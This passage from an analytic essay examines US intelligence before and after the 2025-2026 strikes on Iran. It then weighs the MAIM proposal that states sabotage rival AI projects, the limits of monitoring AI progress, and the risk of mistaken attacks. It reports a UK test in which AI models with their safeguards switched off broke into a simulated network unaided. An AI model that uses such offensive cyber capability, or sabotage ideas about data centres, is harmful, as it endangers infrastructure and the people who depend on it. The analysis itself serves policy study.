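Trump announced that the bombers had obliterated Iran's nuclear programme. On 23 June the Defense Intelligence Agency issued an early assessment that they had set it back by only a few months. According to Price, Jalonick and colleagues (2025), the agency found that the entrance to Fordow had collapsed but that the underground structure had survived. It also thought that Iran's centrifuges were largely intact, and that Iran had moved at least some of its highly enriched uranium beforehand. Intelligence officials had warned before the attack that Fordow might survive in this way.

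The White House called the assessment "flat-out wrong". The agency had expressed only low confidence in it, which is reasonable for a report written a day after the bombing. At a press conference that week, Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, cited CIA, Israeli and international assessments to argue that the bombing had set Iran's nuclear programme back by years. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, left the question to the intelligence agencies, according to Just Security.

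Part of this argument was about what "the programme" meant. Vice President JD Vance said that even if Iran still had its uranium, it could no longer enrich it to 90 per cent or make it into a weapon, and that this amounted to obliterating the programme. Whether others could agree with him depended on whether they defined the programme as its large plants or as the material and knowledge needed for a bomb. Eric Brewer, a former intelligence analyst whom Price and colleagues interviewed, thought Iran still had a solid foundation for a secret programme, though it would start at a disadvantage because it had lost vital equipment and people.

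The uncertainty lasted because inspectors could not inspect the sites. By May 2026, according to the Miami Herald, the IAEA still estimated that Iran had enough highly enriched uranium for ten bombs and thought about half of it was in tunnels at Isfahan, but it could not confirm this. The attack had reduced Iran's ability to make a bomb quickly, but had also left the rest of the world with less information about whether it was trying to make one.

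### Warnings before the second attack

Early in 2026 Iran was weaker than it had been for decades. European governments had restored international sanctions, its economy was failing, and its government had killed thousands of people while suppressing protests. According to Ynet's *Pentagon*, the Pentagon repeated in its strategy for the year that American bombs had destroyed the nuclear programme, but noted that Iran's leaders did not rule out trying again. In early February Netanyahu went to Washington to argue that a heavy attack could quickly break Iran's military and might bring down its government.

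Several of Trump's officials disagreed. Just Security's *When Warning Loses to Permission* cites press reports that Ratcliffe called the plan for regime change "farcical" and that Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, dismissed it with an obscenity. *Missing Intelligence*, from the British defence institute RUSI, adds that the CIA thought that if Khamenei died, hardliners from the Revolutionary Guards, Iran's most powerful military force, might replace him.

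The fullest account of the warnings appeared in The Wall Street Journal in August 2026, and The Jerusalem Post's *Gabbard warned Donald Trump an Iran attack could close Hormuz* summarizes it. Trump called Gabbard to the Oval Office to discuss a full-scale attack. She warned that killing Khamenei could produce a government keener on nuclear weapons, that Iran might quickly close the Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the world's oil passes, and that it might attack American forces and allies across the region. Vance argued for negotiating first, saying that if the talks failed, Trump would have a stronger justification for a swift and overwhelming attack. Other officials worried about casualties and low stocks of weapons. Hegseth and Caine said repeatedly that the military could handle any complications, and Trump sided with them. In Just Security's account, however, Caine set out the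 risks and made no recommendation.

These stories come from unnamed officials. Most of them spoke after the war had gone badly, when anyone who had been present at the discussions had a reason to say they had been sceptical. But the reports contain the same main warnings, and RUSI cites similar leaks from earlier in the year.

The attack began on 28 February, during talks on Iran's nuclear programme. According to the House Republican Policy Committee's *Background on Iran and Operation Epic Fury* (2026), the targets included Iran's leaders, nuclear-related sites, missile plants and air defences, and the early strikes killed Khamenei. The CIA had located him precisely, so intelligence determined the timing of the attack, although it had not dissuaded Trump from attacking. Trump announced the operation in a video on social media at two in the morning. CSIS's *Operation Epic Fury and the Remnants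 of Iran’s Nuclear Program* notes that Congress received no public briefing, and that the administration notified the eight senior members only shortly before the bombing.

Much of what the officials had warned of then happened. Iran attacked Gulf states as well as American and Israeli targets, and it restricted traffic through the strait. Mojtaba Khamenei succeeded his father, and Gabbard confirmed to Congress that the agencies considered him more hardline. She also agreed that the United States was less certain about Iranian leaders' intentions than it had been 60 days earlier. The first campaign lasted 40 days, and 42 US aircraft were lost or damaged in it, according to Dawn's *Congressional report details losses of 42 US aircraft in Iran campaign* (2026).

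### What Gabbard wrote and what she said

On 18 March 2026, in the third week of the war, Gabbard appeared again before the Senate Intelligence Committee. The senators received several versions of the agencies' view of Iran's nuclear work before the attack.

| Version | Iran's nuclear work between the two attacks |
|---|---|
| Written testimony | The 2025 attack "obliterated" enrichment, and Iran had made no efforts to rebuild it |
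| Spoken statement | Iran "was trying to recover" from severe damage to its nuclear infrastructure |
| Agencies' annual report | Iran "was intending to try to recover" from the damage |
| Gabbard's answers to senators | Iran "maintained intention" to rebuild enrichment |

The written version, Gabbard (2026), added that the entrances to the bombed underground sites had been buried and sealed with cement. The annual report, ODNI (2026), dealt with Iran's intentions, and Al-Monitor (2026) reported Gabbard's remark about "maintained intention". A government can intend to rebuild something without having started, so three of the four versions are compatible. "Trying to recover" is harder to reconcile with "no efforts", unless Iran was repairing something other than its enrichment plants.

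Mark Warner, the committee's senior Democrat, asked why Gabbard had not read out the written passage. She said time was running long. Warner accused her of choosing "to omit the parts that contradict the president", as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported.

The official transcript, *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI* (2026), counts against her explanation. She replaced the passage, about 70 words long, with a different sentence of about 45 words, which saved perhaps ten seconds. Elsewhere she lengthened the statement by repeatedly inserting "the IC assesses" (the intelligence community assesses). In her defence, the new sentence was close to the wording of the annual report. According to Zeale, she also confirmed the written finding when Senator Jon Ossoff read it back to her.

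The analysts apparently met Directive 203's standard for accuracy, but the official who spoke for them left out their judgment. The senators noticed only because they had the written text. A television viewer would have learned that Iran was trying to recover and might reasonably have concluded that it was rebuilding its enrichment plants.

### Whether the threat was imminent

When Trump announced the attack, he said its aim was "eliminating imminent threats from the Iranian regime" (quoted in Congressional Research Service 2026). He also said that Iran had been weeks away from a nuclear bomb. The attack was close to preemptive if he was right, and preventive if he was not.

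Gabbard would not say whether Iran had posed an imminent threat. She told the Senate that judging imminence was not the agencies' responsibility, and she repeated in the House the next day that only the president could do it. Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman, asked her why, in that case, the agencies' staff had jobs. ABC News' *Gabbard doubles down on deferring to Trump* (2026) records that she also declined to say whether Iran had been weeks from a weapon. Ratcliffe, by contrast, said that Iran had posed an "immediate threat" and pointed to its missile build-up during the talks.

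Joe Kent, the director of the National Counterterrorism Center and one of Gabbard's senior aides, had resigned on 17 March because he believed there was no imminent threat and that Israel had drawn Trump into the war. Grossi had said on 2 March that the IAEA had no evidence of a structured Iranian programme to make nuclear weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Military Operations Against Iran’s Missile and Nuclear Programs*. US intelligence agencies thought that if Iran decided to develop a missile that could reach the United States, it could have a usable one by 2035.

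Gabbard had a point, because whether a threat is imminent enough to justify a war is partly a legal and political judgment for which a president is accountable. But that judgment depends on facts that the intelligence agencies exist to supply, such as whether Iran had decided to build a bomb and how long the remaining steps would take. The agencies had answered both questions in 2007. Their written findings in 2026 implied that Iran was not weeks from a bomb, since it had no working enrichment programme and was not rebuilding one. Iran might conceivably have hidden a small enrichment plant, which inspectors could not rule out, but Gabbard did not claim that it had.

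A stronger argument for the war would have been that it prevented a future threat. The White House said in May that the 2026 attack had destroyed the defence industry that Iran used as a "protective shield" for its pursuit of a nuclear weapon. On that view, Iran was unusually weak, it still had the uranium, and waiting would have let it rebuild its missiles and then its enrichment plants. This argument contradicts none of the judgments the agencies published. But under this argument the danger was still years away, which left time for more negotiation.

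### The position by December 2026

In June the two governments signed a memorandum. AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026) gives the main terms from a draft that American officials read to reporters. Iran would at least dilute its enriched uranium, the United States would waive sanctions without permanently ending them, and the strait would reopen. By September the two countries were again exchanging limited strikes despite the truce, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Conflict with Iran* (2026), and American operations had cost $38 billion by the start of August.

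Iran apparently still had its enriched uranium after the two attacks, although that uranium had been the main justification for the first. It remained the main obstacle in the talks in November. RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country* reported that the secretary of Iran's national security council had again refused to send it abroad. On 21 November, Webindia123's *Iran-US negotiations stalled over uranium enrichment dispute, mediators warn of renewed conflict* (2026) reported that the talks had stalled over the stock and that mediators feared more fighting. Gabbard had told the House in March that the agencies were highly confident that they knew where the uranium was. But inspectors still lacked access to key sites in July, according to a Congressional Research Service report that Legis1 summarized.

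### Disputes about facts and disputes about risk

People can disagree about attacking Iran because they believe different things about Iran, or because they fear different outcomes. A simple calculation separates the two. Let *p* be the chance that Iran gets a bomb if nobody attacks and *q* the chance that it gets one after an attack. Let *H* be the harm an Iranian bomb would do and *C* the cost of the war. If stopping a bomb is the only aim, an attack is worthwhile when:

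(*p* − *q*) × *H* > *C*

Suppose two presidents accept an estimate that an attack would cut the chance of Iran getting a bomb from 30 to 20 per cent. The first thinks a bomb would be 20 times as bad as the war, so he considers any reduction above 5 percentage points worth it, and he attacks. The second thinks a bomb would be five times as bad, so he would need a reduction of more than 20 points, and he does not attack. Better analytic standards would not settle their disagreement, because they already agree on the intelligence, and an analyst could not say which of them was right.

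If the attack would instead bring more determined leaders to power and raise the chance of a bomb to 35 per cent, the left-hand side becomes negative. An attack then makes no sense as a way of preventing a bomb, however much a president fears one. The values of *p* and *q* are matters of fact, though nobody can know them precisely.

Most of the argument over the June 2025 attack was about risk. A president could accept all of Gabbard's March testimony and still decide that a week's warning was too little. Just Security similarly suggests that Israeli and American analysts looked at the same information but interpreted Iran's intentions differently. But the argument was also partly about facts, including whether Iranian scientists were already making weapon components and whether the bombs would destroy Fordow.

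The February 2026 decision is harder to defend on risk alone. The agencies thought that Iran was not rebuilding enrichment, which lowered *p*, at least in the short term. They had also warned that killing Khamenei might produce a government keener on nuclear weapons, which raised *q*. A president who accepted both judgments could have justified the attack only if he had a very great fear of a bomb or had other aims. Trump also wanted to destroy Iran's missiles and navy and weaken the armed groups it supported. But on the nuclear question, he seems to have rejected the agencies' facts rather than just weighing them differently.

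### "Permission capture"

Just Security's article on the 2026 war argues that the intelligence agencies gave sound warnings and Trump overruled them, so this was not an intelligence failure. It calls the problem "permission capture", in which rigorous intelligence may be available but loses influence because the president prefers people who make action sound easy. These may be foreign leaders, political loyalists or advisers who have learned that they will suffer for disagreeing with him. The political scientist Richard Betts made a related argument in the 1970s, that national security failures often occur when leaders decide what to do with intelligence rather than when analysts produce it.

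Just Security argues against the more forgiving view that Trump faced conflicting assessments and made a defensible choice that turned out badly. It says most of his advisers flatly rejected the idea that force could bring down Iran's government. That argument applies only to regime change, because an adviser could think Netanyahu's promises absurd and still favour bombing missile factories. Ratcliffe reportedly called the idea of regime change farcical, but he also told Congress that Iran posed an immediate threat, that it would not have honoured a deal, and that regime change was not an aim of the operation.

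The label is also too broad, because critics could apply it whenever a leader overrules a warning. Any president who goes to war against advice will have listened to somebody who favoured war. To support applying it to Trump, critics would need evidence that he would have decided differently without encouragement from people who favoured war, or that he never seriously considered the other side. The Wall Street Journal reported that he summoned Gabbard to hear her views and listened to Vance's case for talks, which is some evidence against the second possibility.

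Trump's public statements are better evidence for the critics. He said that Iran was weeks away from a bomb. If he had simply tolerated less risk, he could have said that Iran was probably not building one but that he would not accept even a small chance. He either believed something his agencies' findings contradicted, or thought the public would not support the war for his real reasons.

The way Trump made decisions also gave the warnings little chance to change the outcome. Treverton (2026), a former chairman of the National Intelligence Council, explains in *How the National Security Council typically functions* that in other administrations, deputies from each department met to test the options against intelligence before the president chose. Under President Obama, his council supplied that group with a steady flow of assessments. The Trump administration halved the National Security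 Council's staff in May 2025 and no longer automatically included the Director of National Intelligence or the chairman of the Joint Chiefs in its meetings. Asked in March 2026 whether his advisers spoke their minds, Trump said they did, and added, "I convince them all to, let's do it my way."

Treverton concluded that Gabbard and her colleagues had played no part in the decision. The later report of her Oval Office meeting suggests that he overstated this. But one conversation with the president is a weak substitute for a meeting where Hegseth and Caine would have had to explain, in front of her, how they planned to keep the strait open.

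Trump had good warnings about both the nuclear question and the likely course of the war, and they did not stop him. The evidence supports this claim more strongly than the broader claim of permission capture, because it is much less certain why the warnings failed. Even the narrower claim is discouraging for anyone hoping that better analysis will prevent mistaken attacks.

### Dismissals and reorganization

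Between the two attacks and after them, the administration removed many of the people who produce and check intelligence. In May 2025 Gabbard dismissed Mike Collins, the acting chairman of the National Intelligence Council, and his deputy, Maria Langan-Riekhof. The council had recently judged that Venezuela's government was probably not directing the criminal gang Tren de Aragua, which contradicted Trump's legal argument for quickly deporting alleged members. Gabbard's office said she was ending the politicization of intelligence, while critics said she was punishing analysts for an unwelcome answer. Emails that emerged later that month supported the critics. In them, Joe Kent, then Gabbard's acting chief of staff, asked for rewriting so that nobody could use the document against Gabbard or Trump.

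In August 2025 the Pentagon removed Lieutenant General Jeffrey Kruse, the director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, two months after the agency's report on the bombing leaked. RUSI thinks he lost his job more because the report contradicted the president than because it reached the press. Officials cited only a loss of confidence in him. The White House and Trump's envoy Steve Witkoff had condemned the leak, which Witkoff called treasonous. An administration can reasonably object to such leaks, but punishing the head of an agency for its low-confidence first estimate would teach other agencies to delay or soften their own.

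That same month Gabbard announced deep cuts to her own office, which she described as bloated and politicized. She also closed the National Intelligence Council's long-range forecasting group, saying that one of its drafts had violated professional tradecraft standards to promote a political agenda. She was justifying the closure with rules that Congress and earlier Directors had introduced to protect analysts' independence. The charge may have been fair, but outsiders could not compare the draft with the standards.

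Gabbard left in June 2026, citing her husband's cancer. Trump replaced her temporarily with Bill Pulte, who had no relevant experience. The removal of about 50 staff that DiMolfetta reported followed within days, and Pulte forced out the office's deputy director, among others. *Citing the 'Deep State,' Trump overhauls the intelligence community* (Myre, 2026) reports critics' view that the president was dismantling much of what the government had built after the attacks of September 2001. Trump justified the overhaul by saying that a "deep state" of hostile officials had been working against him.

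The Senate confirmed Jay Clayton in July by 51 votes to 47. By October, according to Palmer, he had disbanded a team that Gabbard had set up to declassify old files and was returning the office to its traditional work of coordinating the 18 agencies. He had dismissed some officials, reassigned others, restricted executive travel, and stopped a plan to turn the office of the official overseeing the president's daily intelligence briefing into a private dining room. These changes suggest a more orderly office, but they do not show whether analysts feel free to contradict the president, and Curlee doubts that they do.

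The March 2026 hearing offers some evidence on that point. Ten months after the dismissals at the National Intelligence Council, somebody still wrote that Iran had made no effort to rebuild its enrichment plants, although this undermined the president's case for a war already in progress. So the dismissals had not silenced the analysts, but they may have had more effect on senior officials, since Gabbard left that judgment out when she spoke. The effect of the June 2026 removals on analysis may take years to appear.

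Directive 203 and the ombuds post seem to survive on paper, as there is no public sign that Gabbard, Pulte or Clayton revoked the directive or abolished the post. The 2004 Act still requires someone to inspect finished analysis and someone to hear complaints. Only Congress can repeal those duties, but a Director can rewrite the directive without asking Congress. It is unclear how many of the people who evaluate reports kept their jobs through the cuts, or whether analysts still trust the ombuds enough to complain. Clayton could settle much of this by publishing how many reports his office evaluated in 2026 and the results of the annual survey on objectivity.

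## Proposals to sabotage rival AI projects, and how a mistake could happen

In March 2025, three months before the United States bombed Iran, *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposed a way for states to stop each other's most dangerous AI projects, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organization in San Francisco, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang co-founded Scale AI, which supplies data for training AI systems. They argued that a state will sabotage any rival project that could give its owner lasting dominance, and that fear of sabotage can keep states from starting such projects. A later defence, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), compared MAIM to "the ongoing US preemption of Iran's nuclear-development efforts". American intelligence agencies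 argued for years about what Iran was doing, and a state watching a rival's AI companies would probably have less evidence than those agencies had.

### How MAIM would work

Hendrycks and colleagues define superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. If only one state had it, that state might quickly invent new weapons, and perhaps even a way to disable its rivals' nuclear forces. A state that lost control of the superintelligence it built would endanger everyone. Rivals therefore have a reason to stop a project to build it whether or not they expect the builders to stay in control. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, think preventive war is especially plausible if the builder cannot credibly promise not to use its AI to dominate others.

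Hendrycks and his co-authors most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AI systems do AI research without people and each generation designs the next. A lead of a few months could then grow too large for anyone to close.

A state that detected such a project would begin with covert sabotage, such as spoiling the computation that trains a model. It could go on to open cyberattacks, then physical attacks on data centres, and finally attacks on targets unrelated to AI. Starting with the mildest step gives the rival a chance to stop before the damage spreads. Hendrycks and Khoja call this preemption, but it is preventive action, because the rival has not begun an attack and may never intend one.

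To decide when to act, states would rely mainly on spying, watching chips, data centres, total computing power and the activities of leading scientists. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that most data centres do ordinary work. They want states to learn to identify the dangerous projects, so that saboteurs would be less likely to hit a building that only runs chatbots for the public. They suggest AI-assisted inspections. They would also put large data centres in remote places, so that a physical attack would kill fewer people, but this would not help an attacker determine whether the computers inside were training a superintelligence or answering customers' questions.

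### What chips reveal

The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold accepted much of this reasoning but doubted that states could monitor each other's AI projects well enough to act on it. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), he imagines American officials noticing that China is stockpiling advanced chips. They conclude that China is surging ahead and order sabotage, but China is actually preparing a national cloud computing service. The CIA made a similar mistake about Iraq's aluminium tubes, which also had two possible uses.

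A state that counts a rival's chips can also miss the rival's progress. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model it had developed with much less money and infrastructure than leading American models required. Its developers partly credited better algorithms. Arnold quotes a report that senior policymakers from both the Biden and Trump administrations professed to be surprised, as were many American AI developers. This was a fairly easy test for the intelligence agencies because DeepSeek published the model, which a state hiding a breakthrough would not do.

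Later evidence makes chip counts look even less reliable. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs at Google and Meta together probably use less than half of the world's AI compute. A large building full of AI chips is therefore weak evidence of an attempt at superintelligence, although the top companies' share may grow a lot within a few years. Epoch AI also found that the compute used in the first stage of training had become a poorer guide to what a model can do. Developers now also improve models by training them on other models' outputs and giving them extra training in reasoning, which the usual counts often omit.

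In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that public estimates of the compute used to train the company's Claude models had typically been too high. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) reported that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, had required companies to report only models above that number. Kaplan's statement does not rule out that the largest models exceeded it. But a foreign analyst who believed the public estimates would have been looking for projects larger than some of those that advanced the frontier.

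The computation needed to train a given model also falls over time. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by Ho and colleagues (2025), estimated that algorithms were becoming about six times as efficient each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take a thirty-sixth as many, or about 3 × 10²⁴, in two years. A state that kept its detection threshold at 10²⁶ would miss a project training an equivalent model then. If it lowered the threshold to keep up, it would flag many more data centres, most of them harmless.

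Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, so chips are worth counting. A count can rule out some suspects, because a state with very few chips is unlikely to overtake one with a great many. But it cannot show that a state with plenty of chips is doing anything dangerous with them.

### Speed, scattered laboratories and spies

Arnold also worries about time, geography and the spying itself. AI may advance in sudden spurts, and a laboratory could make a breakthrough and use it before a rival's intelligence service understood what had happened. A government that fears being too late and expects no second warning may attack on the first ambiguous sign, which could be a false alarm. Each side would know that the other was thinking this way, which would give both another reason to strike early.

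Hendrycks and Khoja reply that, in most projections, a recursion would take months to years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to disrupt it. Months may be long enough for sabotage but too short for careful analysis. In 2007, American analysts needed months just to test whether their new intelligence on Iran was a hoax. If they had faced a recursion lasting six months, they might have reached the right answer too late to use it.

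AI projects are harder to monitor when development is spread across many places. Arnold counts at least a dozen American laboratories working on the most advanced models, with more in Europe, and some of them operate at many sites. A state could overlook a project divided among several sites if none of them looked alarming. Watching more sites also creates more chances for error. As a hypothetical example, suppose analysts watch 300 harmless sites and have a 1 per cent chance each year of wrongly judging any given site dangerous. They should expect three false alarms a year, and if the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is 95 per cent.

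Spying could reduce these errors, but it can also provoke the conflict it is meant to prevent. A spy who can see how far a laboratory has got can often steal its methods too, so the victim may see the operation as an attempt to win the race. An intruder in a computer network may be there to read files or to prepare to cause damage, and the victim often cannot tell which. A victim that assumes the worst could retaliate for sabotage that nobody planned. If the victim responds with tighter secrecy, the other side will know less and may miss a real threat. Arnold also expects states to spread false information that understates their progress.

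Exaggeration could be just as misleading. All the major American AI companies have said they aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks, or superintelligence. They have reason to exaggerate, because they want to impress investors and recruits. A foreign analyst looking for signs of dangerous intentions would find plenty in their announcements, whatever the companies were doing in private.

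Even excellent access might not settle the matter. The research group METR had Anthropic's cooperation and access to confidential evidence when it examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reported that much of the evidence Anthropic had METR withhold from publication had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were very uncertain about how to put it together. A spy who stole the same documents would have fewer people to ask about them.

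### What uranium offers an inspector

Hendrycks and colleagues compare advanced chips with fissile material. Both are physical, scarce and hard to make, so governments can try to track them. But they have little else in common as evidence of what a country is building.

| | Nuclear weapons | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Main ingredients | Highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and a warhead design | Chips, algorithms, data and skilled people |
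| Amount needed | About 42 kilograms of uranium at 60 per cent enrichment for one bomb, after further enrichment | No agreed amount, and it shrinks as algorithms improve |
| Sign of dangerous use | Enrichment far above what power reactors need | No outward sign, because the same chips can serve customers or train a new model |
| Theft | Stolen material is missing from its owner's stock | A thief can copy a finished model and leave the original in place |
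| Outside access | IAEA inspectors, where the state lets them in | Companies' own disclosures, and evaluators they invite |

Iran's uranium limited how fast it could get a bomb, so in 2007 the American agencies could change their minds about its intentions while hardly changing their estimates of when it could have one. In 2025, people who disagreed about what Khamenei wanted could still agree on the size of Iran's uranium stock. A state judging a rival's AI project would have to guess at the rival's intentions without any comparable measure of its capability.

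Uranium enrichment also helped governments recognize when Iran had moved closer to a bomb, because reaching 60 per cent was a public, measurable step. AI research has no such step between AI helping people and AI working alone. The change is gradual, and the METR evaluation shows how much experts can disagree about how far a company has got. Readers argued for months about the footnote in which the agencies defined Iran's "nuclear weapons program", and "fully automated AI research" would be much harder to define.

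Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose the closest AI equivalent to nuclear material accounting. Each company would log every job its chips run, including the job's purpose and how much chip time it used. Dean and Larsen concede that their basic method would not withstand determined cheating, but think extra measures could limit the error to about 6 per cent. At a company with a million chips, an error that size could hide the work of 60,000.

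Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* suggests tracking how much AI research AI systems perform, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. OpenAI and Anthropic have also published their models' pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Kaplan notes that this loss does not depend on the later stage, which teaches models skills such as writing code and solving scientific problems. A rival state does not have the company records that all these measures require.

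### Would a superintelligence bring dominance?

A state could correctly detect an attempt at superintelligence and still be wrong about the danger. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Wildeford and Delaney, questions whether the first country to build one would dominate the rest. It suggests that the leader may never get far ahead if AI improves steadily, that a rival might steal the finished model, and that nuclear forces might survive anything a new superintelligence could devise. The political scientist James Fearon similarly argues that countermeasures could defeat attempts to disarm a nuclear state, in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection of essays by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025).

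With Iran, everyone knew what a nuclear weapon does. A president considering an attack on an AI project would have to judge whether the project existed, whether it would succeed, and what success would mean. The last answer depends on a technology nobody has built yet.

Hendrycks replied to Wildeford and Delaney that the gap between rivals is what matters. If both sides were confident that the gap would stay small, neither would have much reason for sabotage. This clarification is sensible, but it means a state has to estimate both its rival's progress and its own, then forecast how the gap will change.

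### Red lines and weak threats

Nuclear deterrence works partly because a nuclear attack is unmistakable. Wildeford and Delaney object that AI progress has no equally clear event, so a state could advance in small steps, none of which seemed to justify an attack. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt the development of superintelligence, thinks automated research would be too late a red line. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), he argues that a recursion might be only a short step beyond ordinary automated programming. He would draw the line much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. A state could monitor that line more easily, but it would be threatening to attack projects much less likely to be dangerous.

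Abecassis also says the argument is circular. Hendrycks and colleagues say the threat of sabotage would give states the leverage to demand inspections. But a state cannot credibly threaten to punish activities it cannot detect, and it needs the inspections to detect them. It could threaten other targets instead, but that would look like blackmail and carry a greater risk of war.

Sabotage might only slow a rival's AI project. Developers save their work as they train a model, so they can usually go back to an earlier version. Abecassis notes that Stuxnet wrecked only a small share of Iran's centrifuges, and that in the war games he has seen, sabotage slowed both sides without stopping either. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr of the research organization RAND argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in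 the other's territory without nuclear weapons. In an earlier critique of MAIM, from 2025, he and his colleagues Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller warned of "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side scrutinized the other with near-paranoid intensity.

Leaders have more reason to hold back if sabotage is unlikely to work, but a very great fear of superintelligence makes mistaken attacks more likely. Suppose a leader thinks domination by a rival would be 50 times as bad as the consequences of sabotage. If sabotage were certain to work, that leader should attack any project with more than a 2 per cent chance of bringing domination. Even if the analysts' probabilities were perfect, 49 of every 50 attacks at that threshold would hit a project that would never have given anybody dominance. If sabotage worked only one time in five, the threshold would rise to 10 per cent, and nine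 in ten attacks at that level would still be unnecessary.

Cheaper sabotage also makes mistaken attacks more likely. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, on tests of two OpenAI models against its hardest simulated company network. Both models broke into the network in every completed run, without human help. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, in about five hours. The median cost was $168. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, the network had no active defenders, and a setup error had given the models extra access at the start. Breaking into a network is also much easier than permanently stopping a research programme. Still, many more states may soon be able to attempt the lowest steps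 of the ladder, and better hacking would also help them spy.

If the victim retaliated, however, the financial cost would be a small part of the harm. Wildeford and Delaney point out that American nuclear policy in 2018 left open the option of a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China might prefer risking American dominance to risking a nuclear response.

### How likely an attack is

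In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper, Burdette and Demelash set out the conditions that push states towards preventive attack and applied them to AGI. In the later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, they concluded that the probability of war was low. They thought an attack relatively more likely if a state was trying to preserve its monopoly on AGI than if it was trying to prevent a rival from getting one. A state protecting its monopoly would have to judge whether a follower was about to catch up, and Washington can misjudge a follower, as it did with DeepSeek.

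Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find reasons both to doubt and to believe that China or the United States would risk war over the other's AI research. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine either country fighting a nuclear-armed rival over apparently harmless research. But American leaders risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and either country might take a similar risk if it could plainly see an intelligence explosion under way in the other.

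Oscar Delaney has since estimated probabilities for the argument in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, with China as the saboteur. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If it did expect this, he gives a 60 per cent chance that it would carry out serious sabotage, and if it did so, a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying these gives about 25 per cent for the whole sequence, in which sabotage and threats delay AI by at least six months. These are one researcher's guesses. The 25 per cent also leaves out the cases in which China carries out the sabotage and the United States does not back down, which on his figures have a probability of about 17 per cent.

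### The defence of MAIM

Hendrycks and Khoja answered Arnold, Abecassis, the RAND critics, and Wildeford and Delaney in September 2025. They mainly argued that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs are dangers of any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. In their view, frightened states would consider sabotage anyway, and MAIM would at least encourage them to talk about red lines, escalate gradually and accept inspection. They also don't think a red line has to be precise. The United States has never said exactly which cyberattack would bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tried to test that threshold.

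They are right that states do not need a theory to sabotage one another, as the attack on Natanz shows. But they also want norms to become "more accepting of efforts to disrupt" AI projects. Wildeford and Delaney observe that training an AI model currently seems legitimate, while bombing a data centre does not. That attitude helps prevent mistaken attacks. If it weakened before inspections were in place, MAIM would make such attacks more likely, and the proposal does not ensure that inspections would come first.

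Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that early sabotage can serve as a warning to a rival that it has crossed a line. A covert operation may be a poor warning, since the rival could mistake it for an ordinary failure. Iran's centrifuges often broke down without any sabotage, and AI training runs fail for many innocent reasons. A company that blamed a software fault would carry on, and the saboteur might mistake this for defiance and escalate.

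MAIM's proponents claim that pressure leads to cooperation, and Iran's record gives this some support. The American agencies credited pressure with the halt of 2003, and sanctions helped to bring about the agreement of 2015. The threat of force may also have helped to open Iran's programme to inspection, but attacks closed it again. Inspectors lost access after the killing of Fakhrizadeh, and lost track of the uranium after the bombing in 2025. MAIM depends on threats, but even the lowest step on its escalation ladder is an attack.

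Some RAND researchers would rather make sabotage pointless. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge unevenly through many small advances, with no single moment worth going to war over. He proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, gather better intelligence on them, and disperse, hide and harden their own systems. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also favour resilience over racing or restriction in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. A state confident it could survive a rival's breakthrough would have less reason to attack on thin evidence. But hidden and scattered data centres would be harder for a rival to watch, and a nervous government might assume they concealed the project it feared most.

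## Analytic rules applied to a suspected AI project

Suppose a rival state buys 300,000 advanced AI chips in a year. It builds a data centre in a remote province, behind two fences and armed guards. Its leading AI company stops releasing its models and describing its methods. The president of another country is thinking of sabotaging the site and asks the intelligence agencies whether the project is a bid for superintelligence.

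The case and all its numbers are invented. No published work appears to apply the 2007 estimate to AI, so the comparisons with Iran and Iraq are analogies rather than findings.

### Four explanations for one building

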